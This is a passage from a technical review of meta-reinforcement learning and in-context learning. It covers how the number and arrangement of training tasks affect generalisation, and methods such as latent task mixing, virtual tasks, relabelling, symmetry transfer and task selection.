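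With few training tasks, the network gave correct answers on those tasks immediately, and more examples did not help. With more tasks, it improved as it read examples, but only on tasks from the training set. With at least $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks, including tasks made from pictures of clothing, although it had trained only on digits. After 99 examples, it labelled 74% of new scrambled digits and 62% of scrambled clothing correctly.

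These stages match the two kinds of overfitting in supervised meta-learning. A scrambled image can reveal which projection produced it, so a network can recognise a training task without using its labels. This is memorisation overfitting. A network shows learner overfitting if it needs the examples but can only use them to identify a training task. In the regression problem, the inputs look the same in every task, so only learner overfitting is possible, as in the half-circle.

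Network size seems to have two opposite effects. Kirsch and colleagues' small Transformers could not learn a general method, but in the regression experiments extra capacity raised the number of tasks needed. These results are compatible if a network must be large enough to learn the general method, but capacity beyond that makes individual tasks easier to store.

Adding tasks could also make training fail. Networks spent long periods on a loss plateau, which lasted longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches. Within 50,000 training steps, networks generalised only with large batches and an intermediate number of tasks. Using the same label order for part of each batch removed the plateau. A network that does badly with many tasks may therefore need better training rather than fewer tasks.

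An LSTM, a recurrent network like the ones in many meta-RL agents, labelled only 25% of the new digits correctly. Across architectures, how much information a network could carry forward from its examples predicted performance better than its number of parameters did. Thresholds measured on Transformers may therefore not apply to the small recurrent networks in the half-circle experiments.

### Generalisation that fades

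A network can learn to generalise and then lose the ability. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that networks trained on a classification problem first learned to use the examples in their input. With much longer training, they came to rely on associations stored in their weights, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work in the same setting had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, so it had looked permanent.

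Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They studied regression, classification and a problem where the network sees balls drawn from one of $N$ urns and predicts the next one. They model the network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors. After an amount of training $t$, the weights are given by

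$$\ln\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} = \gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(N) - \Delta C(N).$$

$\Delta L(N)$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and $\Delta C(N)$ is the penalty for its greater complexity. Ridge regression is equally simple for any number of tasks, whereas the memorising predictor must store all $N$. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ control how quickly training evidence builds up. Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the memorising predictor's better fit counts for more and can eventually outweigh the penalty.

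Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the point at which the network switches:

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\Delta C(N)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(N)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Adding tasks increases the storage required and reduces the advantage in loss, and both changes delay the switch. In the urn experiments, the delay grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as the formula predicts.

The model has only three adjustable constants in each setting, and its weights correlated at 0.98 or higher with the networks' measured positions between the two predictors. Its weakest point is its estimate of complexity, for which Wurgaft and colleagues used the compressed file size of the code and data each predictor needs. This may be a poor guide to how hard a predictor is for a Transformer to learn. They also found that wider networks memorised more, which the model represents as a smaller penalty for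 complexity.

Their results conflict with one conclusion of Raventós and colleagues. In the urn problem, networks slowly shifted towards memorising even with many tasks, so a threshold measured over a limited training period may partly depend on when training stopped. Under the formula, generalisation can still last indefinitely in practice, because $t^*$ becomes extremely large once the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

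### A race and a storage limit

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internals of a two-layer Transformer they had trained on sequences from $N$ Markov chains with ten states each. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, so a ten-by-ten table of probabilities fully describes each task.

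The network developed separate circuits for generalising and memorising. The generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and averages what came next. The memorising circuit compresses the sequence into a task vector that identifies one of the training chains, then retrieves that chain's probabilities. When the researchers replaced the task vector with one from another chain, the network made predictions for that chain.

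Which circuit the network used depended on both the number of chains and the length of training:

| Training chains | After the first stage of training | After much longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorises | Memorises |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises | Memorises |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalises | Probably still generalises |

The lower threshold comes from competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit. Adding chains slows memorisation but barely affects how long the generalising circuit takes to form. The circuit that becomes useful first receives most of the later training signal, which holds the other back. With 94 chains, some runs memorised and others generalised, even though they differed only in their random seed. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on each circuit. Slowing the generalising circuit roughly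 doubled the threshold, and helping the memorising circuit by supplying the identity of the current chain raised it about tenfold.

The upper threshold appears to be a limit on storage. It is less certain than the lower threshold because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from the increasing time networks took to memorise. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains networks memorised, gave about 5,000. Between the two thresholds, whether there are "enough" tasks depends on when training stops.

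The memorising circuit works much like the task encoder of PEARL or VariBAD. Gibson and colleagues tested a simplified network with only this circuit and found that it could also generalise if there were enough training chains and the task vector had about 100 numbers, enough for the whole table of probabilities. With few chains, it memorised even when the vector was that large. An encoder trained on a small set of tasks therefore may not learn to represent new ones, even if its task latent has room to describe any task.

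### Generalising as unfinished memorising

Generalisation can appear and then fade without separate circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, returned to linear regression but replaced the Transformer with kernel regression, which combines fixed features of its input and learns no new ones. Kernel regression first predicted with the average training task, then learned to estimate the task from the examples. With enough data, it would shift its estimates towards the nearest training tasks.

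Their explanation starts from the quantity

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j x_j.$$

With standard normal inputs, this estimate averages exactly $w$, whether or not $w$ is a training task, so a predictor that uses a suitable multiple of it generalises. Turnbull and Simon show that the memorising predictor can be written as a sum of polynomials whose simplest terms are approximately this estimate. Those terms depend only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, while the more complex terms depend on finer details of the set and pull the estimate towards individual tasks. Kernel regression learns the simple terms first, so the generalising solution is an underfitted version of the memorising one.

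If this is right, a few well-chosen tasks should be enough for generalisation. Turnbull and Simon tested this in three dimensions with four tasks that had zero mean and the same variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with fixed random features began to learn the generalising solution after about a million training sequences. Once it had learned this, it generalised almost perfectly, and it had not begun to memorise after a billion sequences.

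They also trained 12-layer Transformers on sets of 256 tasks in eight dimensions. They matched the mean and covariance of every set to the true distribution, then in some sets also adjusted the fourth-order statistics, which describe how heavy the tails are. When these statistics matched those of a Gaussian distribution, the network generalised throughout training. When 30% of the original deviation from Gaussian values remained, the network began to memorise, but later than with an unadjusted set. All the sets were the same size, so the arrangement of tasks must matter independently of their number.

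Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. This is well supported for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the only problem they studied. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues' interventions provide direct evidence for the race between circuits. The two explanations may apply to different problems, or they may describe the same preference for simple solutions at different levels of detail.

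### What carries over to agents

The argument about the $N$-point prior applies to agents in the same way. The supervised experiments add evidence, which the argument alone could not provide, that trained networks come close to the optimum under that prior when there are few tasks and can generalise by falling short of it when there are many.

Longer training probably has a similar effect in reinforcement learning. The MAML agent trained on ten Meta-World activities improved on new activities at first and later specialised in the training ones. However, most studies compare batch sizes at only one training length. Humplik and colleagues, for example, compared their bandit agents after 500 training iterations, so their finding that batch size made little difference may not hold for longer training.

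The main difference is that an agent has to collect its own evidence. In the regression problem, a network that memorises still receives all the information it needs about a new task, but misuses it. An agent that explores badly may never receive that information, and perfect inference could not make up for the gap. Poor exploration can also limit what an agent learns during training, because an agent that never finds a reward cannot learn how the tasks differ. The number of tasks needed for good inference may therefore be too small for good exploration. However, an agent can choose actions that quickly reveal the task, which the supervised networks cannot do.

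Reinforcement-learning tasks may also have no simple general rule. Ridge regression is a short formula that works for every regression task, and sweeping the arc is a similarly simple strategy for the half-circle. But in the binary-string problem of Tamar and colleagues, an arbitrary table determines the right action for each string, so a preference for simple solutions would not help with unseen strings.

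### The search for a threshold in reinforcement learning

No reinforcement-learning study seems to have found a comparable sharp threshold. Wang, Shao and colleagues reported the closest result, a minimum of 10,000 random MDPs, but they trained their model by imitation, which is a form of supervised prediction.

The improvements look gradual when agents learn from rewards. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents to combine objects by pushing them together, then switched to new combinations. At the switch, the success rate fell by about 0.95 for agents trained on one combination and by about 0.5 for agents trained on 1,000. The agents' weights kept changing after the switch, so this measures transfer between training sets rather than adaptation within a task. *Meta-DT* (2024), which trains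 agents on recorded data, compares 15, 30 and 45 training tasks and reports that more tasks usually helped, especially on harder problems.

Other studies use only one batch size, so they can show a generalisation gap but not a threshold. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024), the best agent trained on 100 mazes earned an average reward of 0.65 in those mazes and 0.4 in new ones. It was the only agent in the comparison that improved over 30 attempts at a new maze.

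Gradual improvement does not rule out a threshold. The regression networks' performance also changed smoothly with the number of tasks, and the researchers saw the threshold only when they varied the amount of training as well. A comparable test would vary the agents' training time at each batch size and check whether extra training raises or lowers their return on held-out tasks. Recording how often the agents find the reward would help distinguish a change in inference from a change in exploration.

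Theory does not yet predict where such a threshold would be. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, prove that one of the solutions with the lowest possible training loss makes a Transformer carry out temporal-difference learning, a standard method of estimating future rewards, on the experience in its input. However, training could arrive at a different solution with the same loss. The proof covers only reward prediction under a fixed policy, so the network never has to decide what to explore. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) extends this work by bounding the prediction error, which falls with more reasoning steps until it reaches a floor set by the amount of experience in the input.

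## Experiments that change the training set or the agent's assumptions

If agents fail on new tasks because the training batch leaves parts of the task distribution empty, filling those parts should reduce the failure, even without new real tasks. VariBAD Dream's synthetic goals reduced it on the half-circle, with modest gains at 20 and 30 training goals. Other methods mix the training tasks, enrich the data from each one, reuse one solution elsewhere or discard some tasks. Each relies on an assumption that the training tasks alone cannot confirm. Mixing tasks, for example, assumes that a mixture of two tasks is also a possible task.

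Many of these experiments are out-of-distribution. The researchers deliberately choose test tasks that the training distribution does not contain, so drawing more tasks from that distribution would not cover them. This differs from generalising from a small batch of tasks to others in the same distribution, and success at one does not show that a method helps with the other.

### Mixing the training tasks

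Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, trained agents partly on imaginary tasks. Their method, Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM), combines an RL² policy with a separate encoder and decoder like VariBAD's. Sixteen copies of the agent usually train in parallel:

1. Fourteen copies each work on a real training task, and the encoder produces a latent for each.
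2. The algorithm draws 14 random weights that add up to one and uses them to average the 14 latents.
3. The other two copies move around in the usual environment, but the decoder replaces their real rewards with the rewards it predicts from an averaged latent.
4. All 16 copies train the same policy. As in VariBAD Dream, it receives the predicted rewards but not the latent behind them.

Mixing "run east" with "run north", for example, should produce "run north-east".

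The main test used a seven-by-seven grid with a hidden goal. The 18 training goals formed an inner and an outer group, and the 27 test goals lay between them. The agent had four episodes of 30 steps, and two episodes were enough to visit every cell. In the last episode, LDM reached the goal in an average of 19 of the 27 test tasks over eight runs. VariBAD was optimal on the training goals but failed on most of the test goals. Mixreg, which averages observations and rewards instead of latents, did better than RL² but worse than LDM.

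RL² did well on the test goals early in training, but its return on them fell as training continued. This resembles the behaviour of the supervised networks that first generalised and later memorised.

A further comparison suggests that LDM improves generalisation because its decoder predicts rewards in some of the test cells. The 27 test cells never give a reward in training, so the decoder can learn to predict no reward there, whatever the latent. To prevent this, Lee and Chung used dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the decoder's information about the agent's position. With a dropout rate of 70%, the decoder relied more on the latent and predicted rewards in some test cells. Without dropout, it predicted high rewards only in training cells, and LDM's advantage over RL² almost disappeared. At 90%, the decoder learned poorly and returns fell. Dropout alone does not explain the improvement,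 because RL² did not train stably when the researchers applied dropout to its input.

Lee and Chung also ran three out-of-distribution tests with simulated robots:

| Problem | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, running direction | Four directions, 90 degrees apart | The four diagonals |
| Four-legged robot, distance to the goal | 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3 | 1.75 |
| Cheetah, target speed | 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 | Five speeds from 0.75 to 2.75 |

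LDM had the highest returns among agents not trained on the test range. These robots receive an informative reward at every step, so they don't need to search, and the improvement must come from better inference or better actions. In the last two problems, the training tasks came from continuous ranges and were effectively unlimited. VariBAD still had difficulty with the values in between, which suggests that a large number of training tasks does not help much if none of them is near the test tasks.

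The benefit also faded with training. On the cheetah problem, LDM's test return fell as the real tasks came to dominate the policy's updates, and it fell to RL²'s level sooner when fewer copies trained on imaginary tasks. When five of the 16 copies trained on imaginary tasks, the agent had trouble learning the real ones, and Lee and Chung settled on four.

### How far to mix

Averages of many latents cluster near the centre, a problem that also affected the mixup comparison with VariBAD Dream. When Lee and Chung averaged 14 goals scattered around the robot's starting point, most of the imaginary goals ended up close to the start. They therefore stretched the weights. If $w_i$ are the original random weights and $M$ is the number of latents in the mixture, the new weights are

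$$\alpha_i = \beta w_i - \frac{\beta-1}{M}.$$

These still add up to one, but some can be negative when $\beta$ is greater than 1, so a mixture can lie outside the training tasks. If the latents are independent draws, the variance of the mixtures is

$$\frac{2\beta^2}{M+1} - \frac{\beta^2-1}{M}$$

times the variance of the original latents. The table gives the corresponding standard deviations.

| Latents in each mixture | $\beta$ | Spread of the mixtures, relative to the training latents |
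|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 37% |
| 14 | 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 135% |

LDM mixes 14 latents. Lee and Chung found $\beta=1$ best for most problems but used $\beta=2$ for the goal-distance problem. In another version of the grid, some test goals lay outside the training goals and others between them. Raising $\beta$ improved returns on the outer goals but lowered them on the inner ones, so the best setting depends on where the new tasks lie relative to the training tasks.

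Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (TAVT), usually mixed three latents. They compared values of $\beta$ in three problems, and $\beta=2$ worked best in all of them. By the formula, this setting exactly preserves the spread of the training latents. With $\beta=3$, the agent explored beyond the area where goals could be, and its returns fell.

### Making the virtual tasks more accurate

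TAVT addresses two weaknesses of LDM. First, the layout of LDM's latents may not match the layout of the tasks, so a mixture of latents may not represent a sensible task. Second, LDM generates only rewards, so it cannot simulate a task with different dynamics.

TAVT is based on PEARL. Its encoder learns to make the distance between two latents match a measure of how different the tasks are:

$$d(M_i,M_j)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\,|R_i(s,a)-R_j(s,a)|+\eta\,W_2\big(P_i(\cdot\mid s,a),P_j(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

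The first term is the difference in reward for the same state and action. In the second, $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, and $\eta$ sets the term's weight. The decoder supplies the rewards and transitions because the true ones are unknown.

TAVT creates a virtual task by mixing latents and reusing recorded states and actions from real tasks. For each state-action pair, the decoder predicts the reward and next state that the virtual task would produce. Two further training objectives improve these predictions. The first requires the encoder to recover the mixed latent from the generated experience. In the second, a separate network is trained to distinguish generated from real experience, while the decoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. The policy then trains on both real and virtual tasks.

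Kim and colleagues tested TAVT with two or four running directions, 100 speeds or body masses, and 150 goal positions for a four-legged robot. They also used 50 goal positions in each of two Meta-World activities, reaching and pushing. For these they divided the space of possible goals into 125 blocks. The interpolation test trained agents on the outer 98 blocks and tested them on the middle 27, and the extrapolation test did the reverse. These are the success rates over five runs:

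| Activity | Test | RL² | VariBAD | LDM | PEARL | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | In-distribution | 95% | 73% | 76% | 48% | 98% |
| Reach | Out-of-distribution, interpolation | 86% | 82% | 87% | 52% | 96% |
| Reach | Out-of-distribution, extrapolation | 73% | 82% | 79% | 48% | 99% |
| Push | In-distribution | 98% | 88% | 83% | 61% | 98% |
| Push | Out-of-distribution, interpolation | 79% | 83% | 77% | 79% | 98% |
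| Push | Out-of-distribution, extrapolation | 38% | 65% | 72% | 55% | 92% |

On pushing, RL² matched TAVT in-distribution but succeeded in only 38% of the extrapolation tests, so the two kinds of test should be reported separately. Virtual tasks could improve the in-distribution scores only slightly, because RL² already succeeded in at least 95% of new tasks with 50 training goals.

LDM did not clearly beat VariBAD in any row, given standard deviations of around ten percentage points. Mixing latents alone therefore does not explain TAVT's results. TAVT also did much better than PEARL in-distribution, which suggests that some of its advantage comes from a better encoder or better exploration rather than wider coverage.

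The clearest evidence about coverage comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues removed only the virtual tasks. This significantly lowered returns on out-of-distribution speeds and body masses. They also removed other components one at a time, and each removal made the decoder's predictions for the test tasks less accurate and lowered returns, as one would expect if virtual tasks help only when they are realistic.

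Predicted dynamics caused particular trouble because errors in the predicted next states made the agent overestimate future rewards. Kim and colleagues therefore blended each prediction with the next state from the real task, and the best mixture was only 10% prediction. The virtual tasks thus mostly kept the dynamics of real ones, so the success on new body masses is weaker evidence for generated dynamics than it first appears.

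### Beyond the edge of the training range

Another method targets only extrapolation. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (PLATO), assume that unseen tasks lie farther from the centre of the latents than the training tasks do. PLATO pushes each latent outwards, and a latent at twice the average distance from the centre moves four times as far as one at the average distance. Several decoders then simulate a few steps of the resulting task, and each simulated step has the weight

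$$w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda u}$$

in the policy's training. Here $u$ measures how much the decoders disagree and $\lambda$ controls the caution. The network that estimates future rewards trains only on real data, so errors in the simulation can't directly distort its targets.

PLATO had a higher average return than five other methods on out-of-distribution tasks in all eight families of simulated robot problems. But its assumption does not fit gaps within the training range. If the half-circle's latents were arranged by angle, pushing them outwards would add goals near the ends of the arc and leave most of the gaps between training goals unfilled. Jeong and colleagues report that PLATO kept its advantage on one benchmark where they could not confirm the assumption, so PLATO may also help in other ways.

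### Learning from the logs of ten tasks

An agent that learns from logged data may have gaps in its experience within each task as well as between tasks. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this situation, GENTLE, in *Generalizable Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Data Limitations*. For most problems, they drew ten training tasks and ten test tasks from the same distribution. The logs came from agents already expert in each training task.

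Many earlier methods used contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar latents to data from the same task and different latents to data from different tasks. With only a few tasks, the encoder can do this by recognising where each expert went, without learning how the rewards or dynamics differ. Recognising those paths does not help when the agent later explores a new task by itself.

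GENTLE instead trains its encoder and decoder to reconstruct next states and rewards. It also changes the data so that the expert's route is no longer a reliable clue:

1. Before the main training, it learns a model of each task's rewards and transitions from the logs.
2. For each task, it samples states from that task's log and from the logs of other tasks, in a ratio of one to three.
3. The current policy chooses an action in each state.
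4. The task's model predicts the reward and next state.

Without creating new tasks, this relabelling makes the data from different tasks cover similar situations, so the encoder has to distinguish tasks by their rewards and dynamics.

The results were clearest for a four-legged robot that had to run in a particular direction. The agent collected one episode itself, inferred the direction from it, and then ran. FOCAL is a contrastive method. The returns are averages over eight runs.

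| Method | Return on training tasks | Return on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 188 | 103 |
| GENTLE without relabelling | 207 | 126 |
| GENTLE with relabelling, but using the logged actions | 438 | 356 |
| Full GENTLE | 596 | 464 |

Relabelling corrected a mismatch between the experts' logs and the experience the agent itself collects. It improved returns on the training tasks as well as new ones, so it was not mainly a remedy for having too few tasks. More varied logs had a similar effect on FOCAL, raising its return on new tasks from 103 to 213, but made little difference to GENTLE. Full GENTLE does far better on new tasks than the version without relabelling, but has a larger generalisation gap (132 against 81).

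Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of training directions from four to ten while keeping the test directions the same. Returns on new directions rose substantially as the number of training directions grew, so better data from each task did not make up for missing tasks.

GENTLE depends on models that remain accurate in states from other tasks' logs. The agent did worst when all the sampled states came from the task's own log, but when 12 or 15 times as many came from other logs, training became unstable and returns fell. The researchers attribute this to errors in the models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* that if reconstruction has too much weight in training, the decoder can overfit and mispredict rewards and next states. Zhou and colleagues did not design GENTLE for sparse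 rewards or teach it to explore, so their results provide little evidence about searching for a hidden goal.

### Carrying one solution to distant tasks

All these methods still rely on the policy behaving similarly for similar latents. Nitschke and Talebi (2026) argue in *Hereditary Geometric Meta-RL* that this smoothness helps only near the training tasks. On a circle of radius 1, if each training goal lets the agent handle new goals within a distance $\epsilon$ along the circle, covering every goal takes at least $\pi/\epsilon$ training tasks. In $d$ dimensions, the number grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^d$.

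A symmetry can remove the need for dense coverage. In their navigation problem, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to reach a goal on its edge, and its reward depends on its distance from the goal. If it can reach a goal $z_0$, it can reach any other goal $z = Bz_0$, where $B$ is a rotation, by using

$$\pi(s;z) = B\,\pi(B^{-1}s;z_0).$$

The agent rotates its position back, finds the action it would take for the old goal, and rotates that action forward. Suppose it has learned to reach $(1,0)$ by moving a tenth of the remaining way at each step. The new goal is $(0,1)$, a quarter-turn anticlockwise, and the agent is at $(0.5,0)$. Rotating its position back gives $(0,-0.5)$, where the old policy would move by $(0.1,0.05)$. Rotating this move forward gives $(-0.05,0.1)$, which is a tenth of the way to the new goal.

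The agent has to discover the symmetry from its training tasks. It estimates the directions in which it can change its state and action without changing the reward. It then looks for transformations that map these directions in one task onto those in another and also match the transitions. In a new task, it collects data by moving randomly and then only has to find the transformation that fits, which in this case is specified by a single angle.

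Nitschke and Talebi trained their geometric agent on four goals drawn at random from the circle and tested it on goals from the whole circle. The test is in-distribution, but the training tasks are extremely sparse, since the largest gap between neighbouring goals averages about 190 degrees when four are drawn at random. They compared the agent with CCM, a version of PEARL with contrastive learning. CCM's regret increased with the distance to the nearest training goal, while their agent generalised across the whole circle.

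This supports the coverage explanation, because CCM failed where coverage was missing, and an agent that did not need dense coverage avoided the failure with the same number of tasks. However, Nitschke and Talebi tested only this one problem, in which the symmetry is exact. If a wall stood on one side of the circle, an agent following a rotated policy could walk into it. MetaBFM relies on its linear model of rewards rather than on symmetry, so it would fail in different cases.

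The method also leaves out the problem of searching for the goal. The agent can explore long enough to identify the task before its regret is counted, and a reward based on distance is informative everywhere. On the original half-circle, random movement would mostly produce zero rewards, which are equally consistent with many rotations. Rotating a direct walk to one goal also does not produce the sweep the agent needs to find an unknown goal.

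### Why fewer tasks can sometimes be better

Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti (2020) found in *Information-theoretic Task Selection for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (ITTS) that agents trained on a chosen subset of the training tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on the full set. This seems odd if more training tasks improve generalisation.

ITTS needs five extra validation tasks from the target distribution. It first trains a separate policy to convergence on each training task, then considers the tasks one by one and keeps those that pass two tests:

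1. The task must be different enough from every task already kept. ITTS compares the two tasks' policies in states from the validation tasks, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities.
2. The task must be relevant to at least one validation task. ITTS continues training the task's policy on the validation task for a few episodes and checks whether its choice of actions becomes less random.

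The researchers tried this in six domains, using RL² in four and MAML in two:

| Domain | Training tasks before selection | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 60 | RL² |
| Small mazes | 34 | RL² |
| Four-legged robot, target speed | 40 | MAML |
| Cheetah, target speed | 40 | MAML |
| Krazy World, a grid with goals and obstacles | 40 | RL² |
| Scheduling electrical devices in buildings | 24 | RL² |

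The tests are in-distribution except in the last domain, where Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti chose test buildings to differ from the validation buildings. In all six domains, training on the selected subset led to better results on new tasks than training on the full set, random subsets or the five validation tasks alone. The result for random subsets shows that a smaller set is not better in itself. In the two domains where they tested each criterion separately, neither worked as well as both together.

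An anonymous reviewer gives a likely explanation in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Information-theoretic Task Selection for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In the two running domains, each task is a target speed from a fixed range. Forty random speeds will probably cluster in places. Removing near-duplicates leaves a more even set, closer to the uniform distribution of test speeds.

Removing tasks cannot fill the gaps between them, however. For the cheetah, speeds range from 0 to 2, and the largest gap between 40 random speeds averages about 0.2, four times the average gap. Selecting a subset of these speeds leaves the largest gap at least as wide. In training on the full set, three nearly identical speeds together count three times as much as an isolated one. Keeping only one of the three hardly changes the range of speeds the agent practises, but training no longer favours the cluster.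 This matters especially for MAML, because all tasks share one starting point and a cluster can pull that point away from the other tasks.

The reviewer's comparison with the original MAML results fits this account. When MAML drew new speeds throughout training, its return after three updates was about −60 for the cheetah and 100 for the four-legged robot. With all 40 fixed, unevenly spaced speeds, it was about −90 and 50. The selected subset did better than the full 40 for both robots. It matched the original result for the four-legged robot and was somewhat worse for the cheetah. The numbers come from separate papers, so differences in implementation may also have contributed. Before any updates, the selected subset did much better than the original MAML, and the reviewer suspected memorisation or overfitting to the small set.

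ITTS also uses five validation tasks, which the full-set agents did not have, to judge which training tasks are relevant. If the validation tasks represented the test tasks badly, ITTS could discard useful training tasks. Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti did not report a comparison with an agent trained on both the training and validation tasks, which would show whether using the validation tasks for selection works better than simply training on them. Another reviewer questioned the amount of training needed to learn a separate policy for every task and asked what ordinary meta-RL could achieve with the same amount of extra experience.

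*Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Heuristic Planning* (2021), which also used ITTS, describes selection as effective when dense sampling isn't feasible, though it says more tasks probably help in the limit. Repeating the experiments with 100 and 1,000 starting tasks would test the reviewer's explanation. Large random samples are already spread fairly evenly, so the advantage of selection should shrink as the starting set grows. If the advantage did not shrink, some of the removed tasks must have been harmful for another reason, such as interference.
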